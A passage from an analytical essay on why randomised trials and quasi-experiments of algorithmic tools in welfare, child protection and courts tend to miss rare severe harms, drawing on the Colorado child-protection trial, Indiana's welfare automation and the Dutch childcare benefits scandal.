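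The people most likely to suffer harm may not be in the trial. Stegenga discusses RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone that the manufacturer funded after other evidence linked the drug to heart attacks. The trial had 16 criteria for excluding patients, and its participants had about 40% fewer heart attacks than similar people with diabetes in the general population. Another large trial, ASSENT-2, excluded anyone the investigators thought was at increased risk because of another disorder. Researchers reasonably use such rules to protect vulnerable patients from an untested drug. A welfare department might likewise keep homeless claimants out of a pilot, but it would then learn little about how the tool would affect them once it was used nationally.

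Harm can also fall on people who were not considered participants. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* (Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues, 2024) defines harm to include events that concern "other relevant" people, such as family members, and notes that researchers need consent to collect data from them. The children of a falsely accused claimant may not appear in the claims data. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, a reporting guideline for social and psychological trials, adds indirect harms such as greater inequality between groups or places.

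A tool with a reputation for false accusations might deter eligible people from claiming. Because the reputation spreads to everyone, these people would be missing from both the treatment and control groups, and randomising claims could not reveal the effect. Evaluators would have to randomise whole regions and count how many people claim in each, which requires a much larger study.

### Averages that hide a damaged minority

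In another of the UK government's hypothetical examples, family doctors use an AI tool to prioritise support for patients with a chronic lung disease. Hospital admissions among the roughly 13,000 patients in the pilot fall by 10% relative to a comparison group, and the effect is similar in every subgroup the evaluators test. They conclude that the tool has a positive impact and that there is no evidence that this impact differs between subgroups.

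Suppose that 650 of these patients would have gone to hospital without the tool, and 585 did so with it. The tool may have kept 65 people out of hospital and harmed nobody. Or it may have kept 165 out and put 100 in, by wrongly ranking them as low priority. No sample size can separate these possibilities, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the tool. If the rate of admission is p₀ without the tool and p₁ with it, the share of patients whom the tool harmed can be anything in the range

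max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is 5% and p₁ is 4.5%, so the share harmed could be anywhere from zero to 4.5%. The average alone doesn't rule out 4.5%, though that figure is implausible because it would mean that every patient admitted under the tool would otherwise have stayed out of hospital.

Comparing subgroups narrows the range only if the harmed patients have something in common that appears in the data. Sex and ethnicity would not pick out people whom the tool misjudged because of errors in their medical records. Patients whom the tool ranks low are a more promising subgroup. Evaluators can run the tool on the comparison group without showing doctors the results, and then compare the low-ranked patients in both groups. If the tool leads doctors to neglect such patients, the harm is no longer averaged with the benefits to everyone else. This takes little computing,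 but it raises an awkward ethical question when the tool identifies a patient in danger and the doctor doesn't see the warning.

### Composite indices and near misses

When each harm is too rare to detect separately, evaluators can combine several into a composite index. Suppose five harms each affect one claim in 10,000, all in different families, and the tool doubles the rate of each. The combined rate rises from five to ten per 10,000, and the trial needs about a fifth as many claims as it would to detect one of the harms alone. The child-protection trial described in the next section uses a child-harm index of this kind.

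An index can also hide a rare harm by combining it with more common outcomes. Suppose evaluators combine evictions, which the tool doubles from one in 10,000, with missed rent payments, which affect one claimant in 100 with or without the tool. The combined rate rises from 101 to 102 per 10,000. Evaluators would need nearly 16 million claims per group to detect this, compared with 235,000 for evictions alone. Stegenga makes the same criticism of RECORD, whose primary outcome included every hospital admission for a cardiovascular cause. Many of these admissions probably had nothing to do with either treatment, so they obscured any difference in heart attacks and deaths.

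Broad categories can also hide harms. Junqueira and colleagues warn that grouping a serious harm with a mild one, such as bleeding with bruising, can conceal the serious one, although grouping related symptoms can also reveal a pattern. Stegenga gives the example of a depression scale, commonly used in antidepressant trials, that assigns the same score to all suicidal thoughts short of an attempt. A patient whose passing thoughts became severe and frequent would show no change on that item. Similarly, a benefits database that records only "payment suspended" does not distinguish a week's delay from a year without income.

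An index of harms is safest when evaluators choose its components in advance, include only harms of similar severity that the tool could plausibly cause, and publish each component separately. The separate figures will usually be too small to prove anything, but they let readers see whether a fall in minor harms has offset a rise in evictions in the index.

Evaluations can also count near misses in place of rare harms. These are errors that somebody catches in time, such as an accusation that an official withdraws after opening the file. If officials catch fifty false accusations for each one that gets through, near misses accumulate fifty times as fast as the harm. However, they indicate the amount of harm only if officials keep catching the same share of errors. Officials who come to trust the tool may catch fewer, so recorded near misses could fall while more false accusations get through.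 The control group may also lack a comparable record, because officials there have no flags from the tool to overrule.

Evaluators could add invented claims with known answers to both groups' workloads and measure the share of errors each group catches. This takes officials' time away from real claimants, and it works only as long as officials can't tell the invented claims from the real ones.

### Harms that nobody listed

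The theory of change in the grant-funding example lists one unintended consequence, wrongful rejection. The UK government says it simplified the example, but any real list will also have gaps. Papaioannou and colleagues recommend a three-step method called "dark logic" to identify more possible harms. Researchers first theorise how an intervention could cause harm, then search for evidence on similar interventions, and finally ask the people who will deliver or receive it what worries them.

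One of their examples shows why measuring the usual outcomes is not enough. Secondary schools in south Wales selected pupils aged 12 to 14 for sessions on social and emotional skills. In interviews, some pupils said that selection had stigmatised them and that being chosen meant teachers "hated them more". Others bragged to the group about antisocial behaviour and encouraged more of it. A test of social skills would have missed the stigma. A tool that labels families "high risk" could stigmatise them in a similar way.

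For harms that nobody foresees, Papaioannou and colleagues suggest asking participants an open question, such as whether anything about the study worried them. They found no established method in the literature, so their proposal is sensible but unproven. A trial has an advantage over a complaints line because researchers can ask both groups the same question and compare the answers. But if they contact one group more often, they will hear about more problems in that group whatever the intervention does. In the grant-funding trial, they would need to ask the applicants as well as the officers, since the applicants bear most of the harm. The applicants in the worst difficulty may be the hardest to reach.

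Somebody also has to read and classify the answers. Papaioannou and colleagues report that trial staff already spend disproportionate time recording irrelevant events, and they advise concentrating on the most plausible and serious harms. That is reasonable for a trial with a limited budget, but it makes the evaluation depend again on which harms its designers can anticipate.

A cheaper precaution is to keep the list of who was in which group. If a complaint reveals a new kind of harm three years later, researchers can link the list to court or housing records and compare the randomised groups on an outcome nobody had considered. Data-protection rules may restrict how long a department can keep the list, and the comparison covers only the period before the control group received the tool.

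### What researchers leave out of their reports

Researchers may record a harm and still not publish it. Junqueira and colleagues examined 13 reviews that had checked the reports of 522 medical trials against a 2004 guideline on reporting harms. The share of trials that reported each item in the guideline ranged from 9% to 69%, and reporting improved only slightly after the guideline appeared. Published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides.

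Stegenga cites a review of 133 trial reports from leading medical journals. The review found that 27% of the reports gave no information on severe adverse events, and 47% gave none on participants who withdrew because of an adverse event. Withdrawals matter because researchers often stop collecting data on people who leave, and those harmed by the treatment have the most reason to leave. Stegenga also cites a reanalysis of trials that had reported no statistically significant serious harms. The reanalysis found that the trials' power to detect such harms was between 7% and 37%.

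Reporting of harm is worse for interventions that aren't drugs. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* cites a review of mental-health research that found adequate reporting of harm in 21.4% of drug trials and in none of the others. This is partly because researchers don't expect harm. Papaioannou and colleagues cite a review of protocols for trials of behavioural, lifestyle and psychological interventions. In 10% of the protocols, researchers planned to record no harms because the intervention was "behavioural", and only 15% listed the harms that researchers expected.

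Trials of social policy seem to have the same weakness. *Tell me more*, by Argentin, Abbiati and colleagues, reviewed 91 field experiments published in leading sociology journals since 2000 and found that harms and unintended effects were reported worse than anything else a results section should contain. Very few of the experiments specified their outcomes in advance, which leaves researchers free to choose which results to emphasise. Argentin and colleagues consider harm "understandably less central" in sociology than in medicine. That may be fair for an experiment that sends families information about universities, but harm is central when an experiment tests a tool for stopping people's benefits.

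Poor reporting also makes it harder to combine trials. Grant, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues (2013), in *Reporting Quality of Social and Psychological Intervention Trials*, checked 239 trials published in 2010 in psychology, criminology, education and social work journals. Only 27% reported their primary outcomes fully enough for a meta-analysis. Rare harms are seldom primary outcomes, so they are unlikely to have been reported more fully.

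Government evaluations of AI may do better than these figures suggest. Junqueira and colleagues attribute the omissions partly to limited space in journals, and a department can publish a report of any length. But they also blame poor planning, which longer reports won't fix. Their guideline now asks researchers to explain how they identified harms they had not specified in advance, to say where readers can find data on any outcome they left out, and to report a zero if they observed no harms. It also advises against describing an intervention as "safe", since readers may take the word to mean that it harms nobody. The grant-funding evaluators could have met most of these requests and still misled readers by leaving out the number of overturned decisions in each group.

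## Randomised trials of AI in public services

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a trial from a large Colorado county in which child-protection workers saw a machine-learning risk score for only some reported families. They followed 4,681 children through hospital records, so their main outcomes did not depend on the agency's files. They also published the trial's statistical power for most outcomes, so it is unusually easy to work out which harms they would have missed.

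### How the Colorado trial worked

When someone in the county reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday morning. They hear the allegation, look up the family's history and decide whether to send an investigator, which they do for about 30% of reports. The tool is a regression model trained on about 500,000 past referrals. It estimates the chance that the authority will remove the child from home within two years and shows the team a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 means a chance of 48%.

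The model uses the family's past records, not the new allegation. A child with no history could therefore get a low score even if the caller describes sexual abuse. The workers knew this, and state law requires them to investigate such an allegation whatever the score.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. When a household was first reported, software randomly assigned whether the team would see the scores. That assignment was meant to apply to any later reports about the household. The analysis covers 2,583 children in the tool group and 2,098 in the control group. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of cases where they could see it, but they did not have to act on it.

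Grimon and Mills then obtained records of hospital visits across the state up to June 2022. They counted six kinds of visit that doctors associate with maltreatment, such as those for injuries or exposure to drugs, and averaged them into a "harm index". They excluded visits in the first 30 days after each report because an investigation can itself lead to a child seeing a doctor.

The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with the tool (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the authority placed in foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. Injury admissions fell by 21%, or about 90 admissions, although this result was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). The number of investigations did not change. Teams seem to have been better at choosing which families to visit, since investigators found injuries on 11% of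 the children they visited with the tool and 6% without it.

This is reasonable evidence that the tool helped the average child. But the agency's count of repeat reports fell by only 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills argue that repeat reports are a noisy measure because they depend on who happens to come into contact with the child. An evaluator with only the agency's files would have missed the improvement, and could have missed a deterioration of the same size.

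### Which changes the trial could detect

The first three columns of figures below come from Grimon and Mills. The last is calculated from their published standard errors, using the earlier rule that a study usually detects an effect of 2.80 standard errors.

| Outcome | Control group, per 100 children | Estimated change | Stated power | Smallest change usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority hospital admissions | 54 | −13% | 0.83 | 22% |
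| Injury admissions | 17 | −21% | 0.73 | 32% |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 14 | −12% | 0.60 | 35% |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 8 | −44% | 0.61 | 64% |
| Children removed from home | 3.5 | +8% | about 0.2 for a 15% change | 58% |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.52 | 67% |
| Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code | 1.2 | −16% | 0.30 | 79% |

Grimon and Mills base their power calculation on somewhat generous assumptions. They use a significance level of 10%, and for the hospital outcomes they calculate power from the differences they observed. The 0.73 for injuries is therefore the chance of detecting a large fall, and the chance of detecting a smaller one was lower. They also assume 2,800 children per group, which is more than they had. Their standard errors imply a power of about 0.57 for injuries and 0.15 for confirmed maltreatment.

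Of the hospital outcomes, confirmed maltreatment is the closest to what a child-protection agency exists to prevent, but the trial provides the least information about it. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 71% fall to a 40% rise. If the tool had led teams to overlook enough abused children to raise confirmed maltreatment by a third, the trial would probably have reported no significant effect.

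### Wrongful removals

The authority removed 3.5% of children in the control group, or about 73. The removal rate in the group with the tool was 0.27 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Among the 2,583 children in that group, that interval runs from 30 fewer removals to 44 more. Grimon and Mills warn against over-interpreting the absence of a detectable effect.

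Even a precise removal rate would not show how many removals were wrong. Suppose one removal in ten is a mistake without the tool, and the tool doubles the number of mistakes. About nine more children in the trial would be wrongly taken from their parents. The overall removal rate would rise by 0.35 percentage points, which is less than half the standard error of the trial's estimate. The trial would have had about an 8% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, compared with 5% for a tool that had no effect on removals.

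A panel could have reviewed every removal and marked the wrongful ones. Even then, the trial would have detected the doubling only about 40% of the time at best, because the control group would contain just seven wrongful removals. The review would still have been useful, because seven files are few enough to read closely, and a reader might notice that the team had quoted a score based on another family's records.

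The trial also provides little information about parents. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, but they measure how often investigations happen, not how they affect the adults involved. For example, a child's hospital records would not show that the mother lost her job after a needless investigation.

### The worst one per cent

Grimon and Mills also looked at the children with the highest scores on the harm index. Without the tool, 1.5% of children fell in the worst 1% of the whole sample. With the tool, the share was 60% lower (p = 0.004), which they estimate to be about 20 fewer children.

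This part of the trial is the most relevant to rare harm, because researchers with linked records can count the worst-off children directly instead of averaging them with the rest. If the tool had moved children into this group on a similar scale, the same comparison would probably have revealed it. The researchers needed no extra interviews, and they could count harm to children whom no investigator visited.

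But the finding is based on very few cases. The worst 1% of 4,681 children is 47, of whom about 31 were in the control group and 16 in the group with the tool. Siblings share a home, so the number of separate families may be smaller. Grimon and Mills did not register this outcome in advance. They had registered the six kinds of visit but not how to combine them, and they could have set the cutoff at 2% or 5%. A p-value of 0.004 would stay below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for a dozen such choices, so the result is not easily dismissed, but it still needs to be tested again in a second trial with the outcome registered in advance.

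The index measures frequent hospital use in this group. The typical child in it had a high-priority visit every three months, which could reflect repeated abuse or a chronic illness that a neglectful parent manages badly. Most children with a confirmed maltreatment code were in the worst 1%, which supports the abuse explanation. But the estimated fall in these codes was only 16%, which could easily be due to chance.

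A count of hospital visits also measures death poorly. A child who dies before reaching hospital adds nothing to the index, and one who dies in hospital makes no further visits, so either could appear healthier than a child who visits repeatedly for asthma.

### Deaths and near-fatal injuries

The researchers' entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists record a trial's design before running it, lists near-fatal and fatal injuries among the primary outcomes. The results tables in the 2026 paper cover hospital visits, repeat reports and removals, but give no separate estimate for these injuries.

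An estimate of the effect on deaths would have been of little use. The American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), a set of conference abstracts, includes an estimate that 1,750 American children died of abuse or neglect in 2020. US agencies receive reports about more than seven million children a year. Even if every child who died had been reported, the rate would be at most about one death per 4,000 reported children. At that rate, a trial of 4,681 children would include about one death a year across both groups.

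Researchers would need about 94,000 children per group to detect a doubling of that rate, and recruiting them at the Colorado trial's pace would take 57 years. So the trial could not have detected the failure people fear most from such a tool, in which a team is reassured by a low score and the child is later killed. A department would have to look for that failure by examining each death and checking what the team had seen on the screen.

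The registry also gives some reason to trust the hospital results, because the researchers added detailed definitions of these outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the data. They had originally planned to follow some outcomes for 36 months, but they could observe hospital visits for at most 20 months after a report, and for only about three months after the last reports. The short follow-up may explain why they found no benefit among children who joined in the final quarter, and it would have made a slow harm just as hard to detect.

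### Small groups and missing children

Only 170 children in the sample were Black. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar scores, and the tool appears to have narrowed that gap among low-scoring children. Fewer investigations would be dangerous if some of those children needed one. Grimon and Mills found no sign of increased harm, but say they lacked the statistical power to rule it out.

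The estimated difference between the tool's effect on Black children and its effect on other children has a standard error of 0.38 standard deviations of the harm index. The trial would usually detect a difference only if it were above about 1.1 standard deviations, which is more than twice the gap between children in foster care and the rest. So a tool could severely harm Black children without producing a statistically significant result.

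The analysis left out some children. The system could not score about 9% of calls, including emergencies that staff sent straight to an investigator. Grimon and Mills also excluded 836 children whose cases did not go to a normal team, including reports about foster families. These exclusions make the comparison cleaner, since teams handling overflow cases did not use the tool. But the trial provides no evidence about how the score would work if the county later used it for children already in foster care.

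A software fault in the trial overwrote some of the random assignments for several months, and Grimon and Mills had to drop 238 children whose original group they no longer knew. A correction in March 2021 introduced a new fault. For children with no mother on record, the system randomised each sibling separately, then assigned the whole family to the tool if any sibling had been assigned to it. Three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of being in the control group, instead of one in two.

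Grimon and Mills were able to adjust for this because they could reconstruct how the error worked. The same correction moved 80 children from the control group to the tool group partway through. If all 80 had made no relevant hospital visits, the estimated fall in the harm index would shrink from 0.050 to 0.041 and would no longer be significant (p = 0.101). That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the result's significance can depend on fewer than 2% of the participants.

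The published results have also changed between versions. The abstract that the American Economic Association listed in 2024 reported a 32% fall in injury hospitalisations, whereas the current version reports 21%. The 2024 abstract also reported that teams with the tool investigated more low-scoring children and fewer high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills now attribute that pattern to 544 children whose cases went to overflow groups that did not use the tool. A highly significant reduction in disparities between groups of children also disappeared when they found that a statistical command had mishandled their variables.

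They deserve credit for explaining these corrections. But if choices about the sample and software can change findings about common outcomes, a finding that depends on 47 children warrants even more caution.

### What would happen if workers obeyed the score

Workers in Colorado could ignore the tool, and the trial measured the effect of offering it to them. No children had their cases decided by the score alone, because the law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule under which the authority would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores.

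For some children, the simulation needs outcomes that nobody observed. These include children whom workers investigated but whose scores would not have led to a visit. To give the score its best case, Grimon and Mills assume that these children would have been no worse off without a visit. Even under this assumption, they find that workers who had the tool did at least as well as the simulated rule.

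That is a fair way to argue against full automation, but the simulation cannot detect the severe harm that automation might cause, because the assumption rules that harm out. The simulated rule could leave at home a child with no family history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse, and in the simulation that child would come to no harm.

Counties give their scores different weight. In Pennsylvania, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes a system in which the highest scores make investigation the default, at least when a child under 16 lives in the household. Supervisors can override the default and often do. A trial in which using the scores is optional provides limited evidence about such a system, and even less about one in which supervisors have stopped overriding the default.

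### Northampton County

A second child-protection trial tested a risk score at a later stage, when supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors with the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

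Here the tool clearly affected removals, so wrongful removals are a more pressing concern than in Colorado. The fall in later reports suggests that many of the extra placements protected children, but it is weak evidence that all of them were necessary. Reports could fall even after an unnecessary placement, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported.

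The trial was also too small to settle the question by counting mistakes. If the referrals were split evenly, each group had about 2,400. If the cases are also independent, groups of that size are just large enough to detect a doubling of an outcome that affects one child in a hundred, but far too small to detect a doubling of one that affects one in a thousand. The county could still review individual placements, starting with those of high-scoring children.

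### Douglas County

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran an earlier trial of a similar score in Douglas County, Colorado. They studied whether it changed decisions to investigate, how long those decisions took, repeat reports and foster care placements. The clearest result is their estimate that the score cut processing time by about 5% per referral. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which has an interest in the success of such tools, cites this figure.

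Grimon and Mills describe the trial as underpowered for what happened to children afterwards, partly because of disruption from Covid-19. The groups also overlapped, because chance decided which team had the score on a given day and a family reported again could be in a different group the second time. With even odds, a family reported three times had only a one-in-eight chance of never reaching a team that had the score. If a child in such a family was later injured, researchers would struggle to say which group the injury belonged to. Serious injuries after a misleadingly low score would also be rare, and for both reasons the trial could not detect them.

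Unlike the others, this trial produced evidence of how workers used the scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings covering 207 reports, some with the score and some without. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in between. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for instance by saying the model put too much weight on old events. The researchers identified only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score.

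This helps explain why trials of such tools often find small effects. If the score changes 2% of decisions, detecting an effect on children's outcomes requires a sample 2,500 times as large as if it changed every decision, by the same arithmetic that J-PAL applies to low take-up. In a non-randomised study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) also found small effects on screening that faded over time.

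Transcripts are a good way to notice when workers start to trust a score too much. They can show that a team dropped a case because "it's only a 2", which a table of averages cannot. But reading transcripts is too slow to measure anything rare. Even if every team had seen a score and none of the 207 discussions had gone wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 70, by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

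### A judge in Dane County

Imai and colleagues randomised whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk score when deciding what should happen to people awaiting trial. Eiermann and colleagues count the study among those that found uneven, modest or statistically insignificant effects. Grimon and Mills point out that the study evaluated only one judge.

A randomised trial with only one judge has a sample of one for learning how judges in general respond to a score, however many defendants appear in court. Suppose one judge in ten would follow a high score without looking at the evidence. A trial with one randomly chosen judge would have a 90% chance of missing that behaviour. If it happened to include such a judge, the results would overstate the danger elsewhere.

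The most serious harm in this setting is jailing someone who would have returned to court and committed no crime. It is hard to detect because a defendant in jail has little opportunity to miss court or commit a crime, the two outcomes a pretrial score is meant to predict. The record of someone wrongly detained therefore looks the same as that of someone rightly detained.

Randomisation partly avoids this problem. If judges detain more people when they see the score, and missed hearings and new arrests do not fall, then the extra detention did not improve the outcomes the court was measuring. But a trial can show this only if detention changes enough to affect the averages. If the score caused one needless detention in a thousand cases, the comparison would not reveal it, or show that the defendant had lost a job and a home while in jail.

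A follow-up by Ben-Michael and colleagues, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), puts bounds on outcomes that nobody can observe, much as Grimon and Mills do in their simulation. These bounds are useful for comparing judges with algorithms on average, but they become too wide to be informative when the outcome affects only a few people.

### Trials of language-model assistants

All four trials tested a score that officials see next to a case file. Assistants based on large language models write text, so they can fail in different ways. A benefits department that used one to draft decision letters would want to know how much time it saves and whether the letters are good.

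Suppose 400 officials each write 50 letters, and a random half of them have an AI assistant. With 10,000 letters in each group, evaluators could measure the time saved quite precisely. They might also ask a panel to rate 200 of the assisted letters for clarity and accuracy. Suppose also that the assistant gives the wrong appeal deadline in one letter out of 5,000, and that a claimant who relies on it loses the right to challenge a wrongful decision. The trial would contain about two such letters. The panel would have about a 4% chance of reading at least one of them, and might still miss the error if the letter was well written.

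This harm is easier to find than a wrongful removal because the error is in the text. The department could use ordinary software to compare every deadline and payment in both groups' letters with the case file. This would give a complete count of one kind of severe error, including errors that officials make without AI. The check would still miss a letter that states the deadline accurately but wrongly persuades a claimant that an appeal is hopeless.

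## Quasi-experiments on automated welfare and child-protection decisions

In 2007 Indiana handed the management of its welfare services to IBM. Claimants had to apply online or by phone instead of seeing a caseworker at a local office. They faced long waits at overwhelmed call centres, and staff who tolerated fewer errors. The new system processed applications remotely and did not use machine learning. Performance problems halted the roll-out in 2009, when the system had reached two-thirds of counties, which held 48% of the caseload. The remaining third formed an unplanned comparison group.

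### Difference-in-differences in Indiana

Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used this comparison to estimate how many people lost benefits. They had administrative records of nearly three million recipients of SNAP, which helps poor households buy food; TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children; and Medicaid, which covers medical costs.

The recession of those years makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. As an invented example, suppose each group of counties starts with 100,000 households on SNAP. A year later, the recession has raised the number to 120,000 in the counties that kept their caseworkers and to 102,000 in the automated ones. A before-and-after comparison of the automated counties would show only a 2% rise, with no sign of trouble. But if those counties would otherwise have grown as fast as the others, they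 have 18,000 fewer households on SNAP than they would have had without automation, a shortfall of 15%.

Researchers usually make the same calculation with a regression:

y = a + b × after + c × automated + d × (after × automated)

The variable "after" is 1 in the later period and 0 in the earlier one, and "automated" is 1 in counties with the new system and 0 elsewhere. The coefficient a is the starting level in the comparison counties, b is the change common to all counties, c is any gap between the two groups before the roll-out, and d is the remaining difference, which is the estimated effect. To express the effect in per cent, y can be the logarithm of enrolment.

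Indiana's counties joined at different dates, and enrolment dropped after each group joined. This helps to rule out coincidences such as a factory closure or a local flood. Wu and Meyer also checked that enrolment in the two sets of counties had moved in parallel before automation.

One year after automation, SNAP enrolment was 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, TANF enrolment 24% lower and Medicaid enrolment 4% lower. The declines differed mainly because of recertification, in which people already receiving a benefit must prove again that they qualify. New enrolments fell by similar proportions in all three programmes, but departures rose most in TANF and least in Medicaid. Four years after the state scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than in the other counties.

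These losses were common, and the state already recorded them because an agency that pays benefits has to know whom it pays. Wu and Meyer report nearly identical results for the analyses they could repeat with public county-level figures, so an analyst without access to personal files could have seen much of the harm.

Identifying who had lost out required the individual records. People who dropped out at recertification tended to be needier than other recipients, with lower incomes, less education and more disability. Those whom the new system kept from enrolling tended to be less needy. These patterns partly offset each other, so an evaluator who compared only the average recipient before and after the new system could have missed both.

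Enrolment is still a proxy outcome. Some people who left may no longer have qualified, although the finding about need makes it unlikely that the system mostly removed ineligible people. The enrolment figures also do not distinguish someone who went without Medicaid for a healthy year from someone who lost it halfway through cancer treatment. To identify cases like the second, researchers would have to link the enrolment records to hospital or death data, and they would need a large sample because such outcomes are rare.

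### Why more data would not reveal a rare loss

If an automated system wrongly cuts off one recipient in 10,000, enrolment falls by 0.01%, which is a two-hundredth of the lasting Medicaid effect in Indiana. Difference-in-differences may miss a fall this small even with three million records, because it has a source of error that does not shrink as the sample grows.

The comparison depends on the assumption that the two sets of counties would otherwise have moved in parallel. If they would have drifted apart by 0.1% anyway, because a few more people moved away from one set than from the other, the resulting error is ten times as large as the effect of the wrongful cut-offs. More records would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. Checks on earlier trends can rule out a drift large enough to explain a 15% fall, but can hardly rule out one of 0.1%.

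Wu and Meyer's study also came late, 14 years after the roll-out stopped and long after Indiana had taken IBM to court. It attributed the losses to automation and measured them, but others had noticed the problems while the system was running. A staged roll-out can still limit the damage if someone is monitoring it. Wu and Meyer mention a similar project in Texas, where thousands of cases were wrongly terminated after a roll-out to two counties, and the state cancelled the contract.

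### The Allegheny screening tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a machine-learning score for calls about child maltreatment in 2016. All its call screeners began using the tool at about the same time, so evaluators had no group without it and compared the periods before and after its introduction. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office*, found that screeners became moderately better at identifying children who needed further help. But the evaluation treated the county's own later decisions, such as opening a case, as evidence that a child needed help, so a case opened needlessly would have counted in the tool's favour.

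A fault in the tool, which for a time showed screeners miscalculated scores for some children, provided a more unusual test. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. This is encouraging evidence about a shared failure, which researchers can rarely study as it affects real decisions. However, the finding is an average across all calls, so it gives little information about the child at greatest risk, whose misleadingly low score a screener believed.

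### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, statisticians used a similar method to look for a much rarer harm. From about 2004, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefit as fraudsters. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study by the national statistics office (CBS), describes the practices involved. Officials could reclaim a full year's benefit if a parent had left out a signature or had not paid all of the required contribution to the childcare bill. They investigated parents in groups, which exposed innocent families to intensive checks. Parents accused of intent or gross negligence could not get a suitable repayment plan.

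It later emerged that some of these families had also had children taken into care. CBS examined whether the scandal had caused any of these removals, or whether the same families would have come to the attention of child protection anyway.

An algorithm was only part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that the tax authority used from 2013 to score applications for risk. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. This selection was discriminatory, because lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. The ruinous repayment demands followed from rules and human decisions, and many parents came under suspicion through group investigations by a special fraud team.

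The CBS study cannot separate families whom officials found through a risk score from those they found through a tip-off or a group investigation, because the data CBS received did not record this. *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt* (Omtzigt and Weerwind, 2023), a set of parliamentary questions and ministerial answers, lists what CBS received about each family: identity numbers for parents and children, the children's dates of birth and death, and for some families the date of the fraud team's first correction. Of the 4,885 parents whose dates CBS could use, 1,095 were first harmed in 2012, before the model that Amnesty describes was in use. CBS therefore estimated the effect of being a victim of the scandal, and if it had found one, nobody could have determined how much of it was due to the algorithm.

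### From 25,000 victims to 4,100

CBS started with every parent the government's recovery agency had registered as a victim by July 2022, but its final analysis left out most of them.

| Group | Parents | Why CBS could not use the others |
|---|---|---|
| Registered victims | over 25,000 | |
| Fully assessed by the recovery agency | about 7,500 | Without a full assessment, nobody knew when the harm began |
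| First harmed between 2012 and 2018 | 4,885 | Child-protection data covered only 2011 to 2021, and CBS wanted one year before the harm and three years after it |
| Included in the comparison | 4,100 | The rest had received no childcare benefit in the year of harm or the five years before it |

The date mattered because the tax authority's systems recorded every reclaim, including justified ones. For example, the authority might ask for some money back because a parent's income had risen. Only someone who read the whole file could tell which reclaim was the first wrongful one.

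CBS could do little to check whether the families it kept resembled those it lost. Similar shares had a Dutch background, 29% of fully assessed parents and 32% of the others. But CBS did not know how much money the tax authority had demanded from any of them. The recovery agency generally assessed parents in the order they came forward, and those who came forward early may have been the most desperate or the best informed.

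### How CBS matched the families

Comparing the victims with ordinary parents would have been badly misleading. About half of the victims were single parents, and 44% had incomes in the lowest fifth, compared with 11% of other recipients of childcare benefit. In the year before the tax authority first wronged them, about 3% already had a child-protection order in the family, compared with less than 1% of other recipients. In such an order, a court places a child under supervision or transfers parental authority to a guardian.

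CBS therefore looked for a close counterpart to each victim among about 1.26 million other recipients. It first estimated each person's probability of becoming a victim, known as a propensity score, from ten characteristics, including income, education, single parenthood, arrears on health insurance, use of mental health care and whether anyone in the household had been a suspect in a crime. It then matched each victim to the recipient with the closest score among those from the same year with the same country of origin and number of children. This gave 4,100 pairs, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the characteristics in the model.

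The coefficients that CBS published imply that about 4% of the victims' families had a child-protection order within three years, as did about 4% of the matched families and about 1% of other recipients.

| | Order in the year before | Order in the three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 2.6% | 4.0% | +1.4 points |
| Matched families | 2.7% | 4.0% | +1.3 points |

Both rates rose largely because there is more time for an order to be made in three years than in one. The estimated effect of the scandal is the difference between the two changes, which corresponds to d in the Indiana regression. That difference is 0.1 percentage points and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.79).

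Victims of the scandal were about four times as likely as other recipients to have a child-protection order, but most of that gap existed before the scandal. The figure alone could therefore lead a reader to overestimate the scandal's effect.

### How many families CBS could have missed

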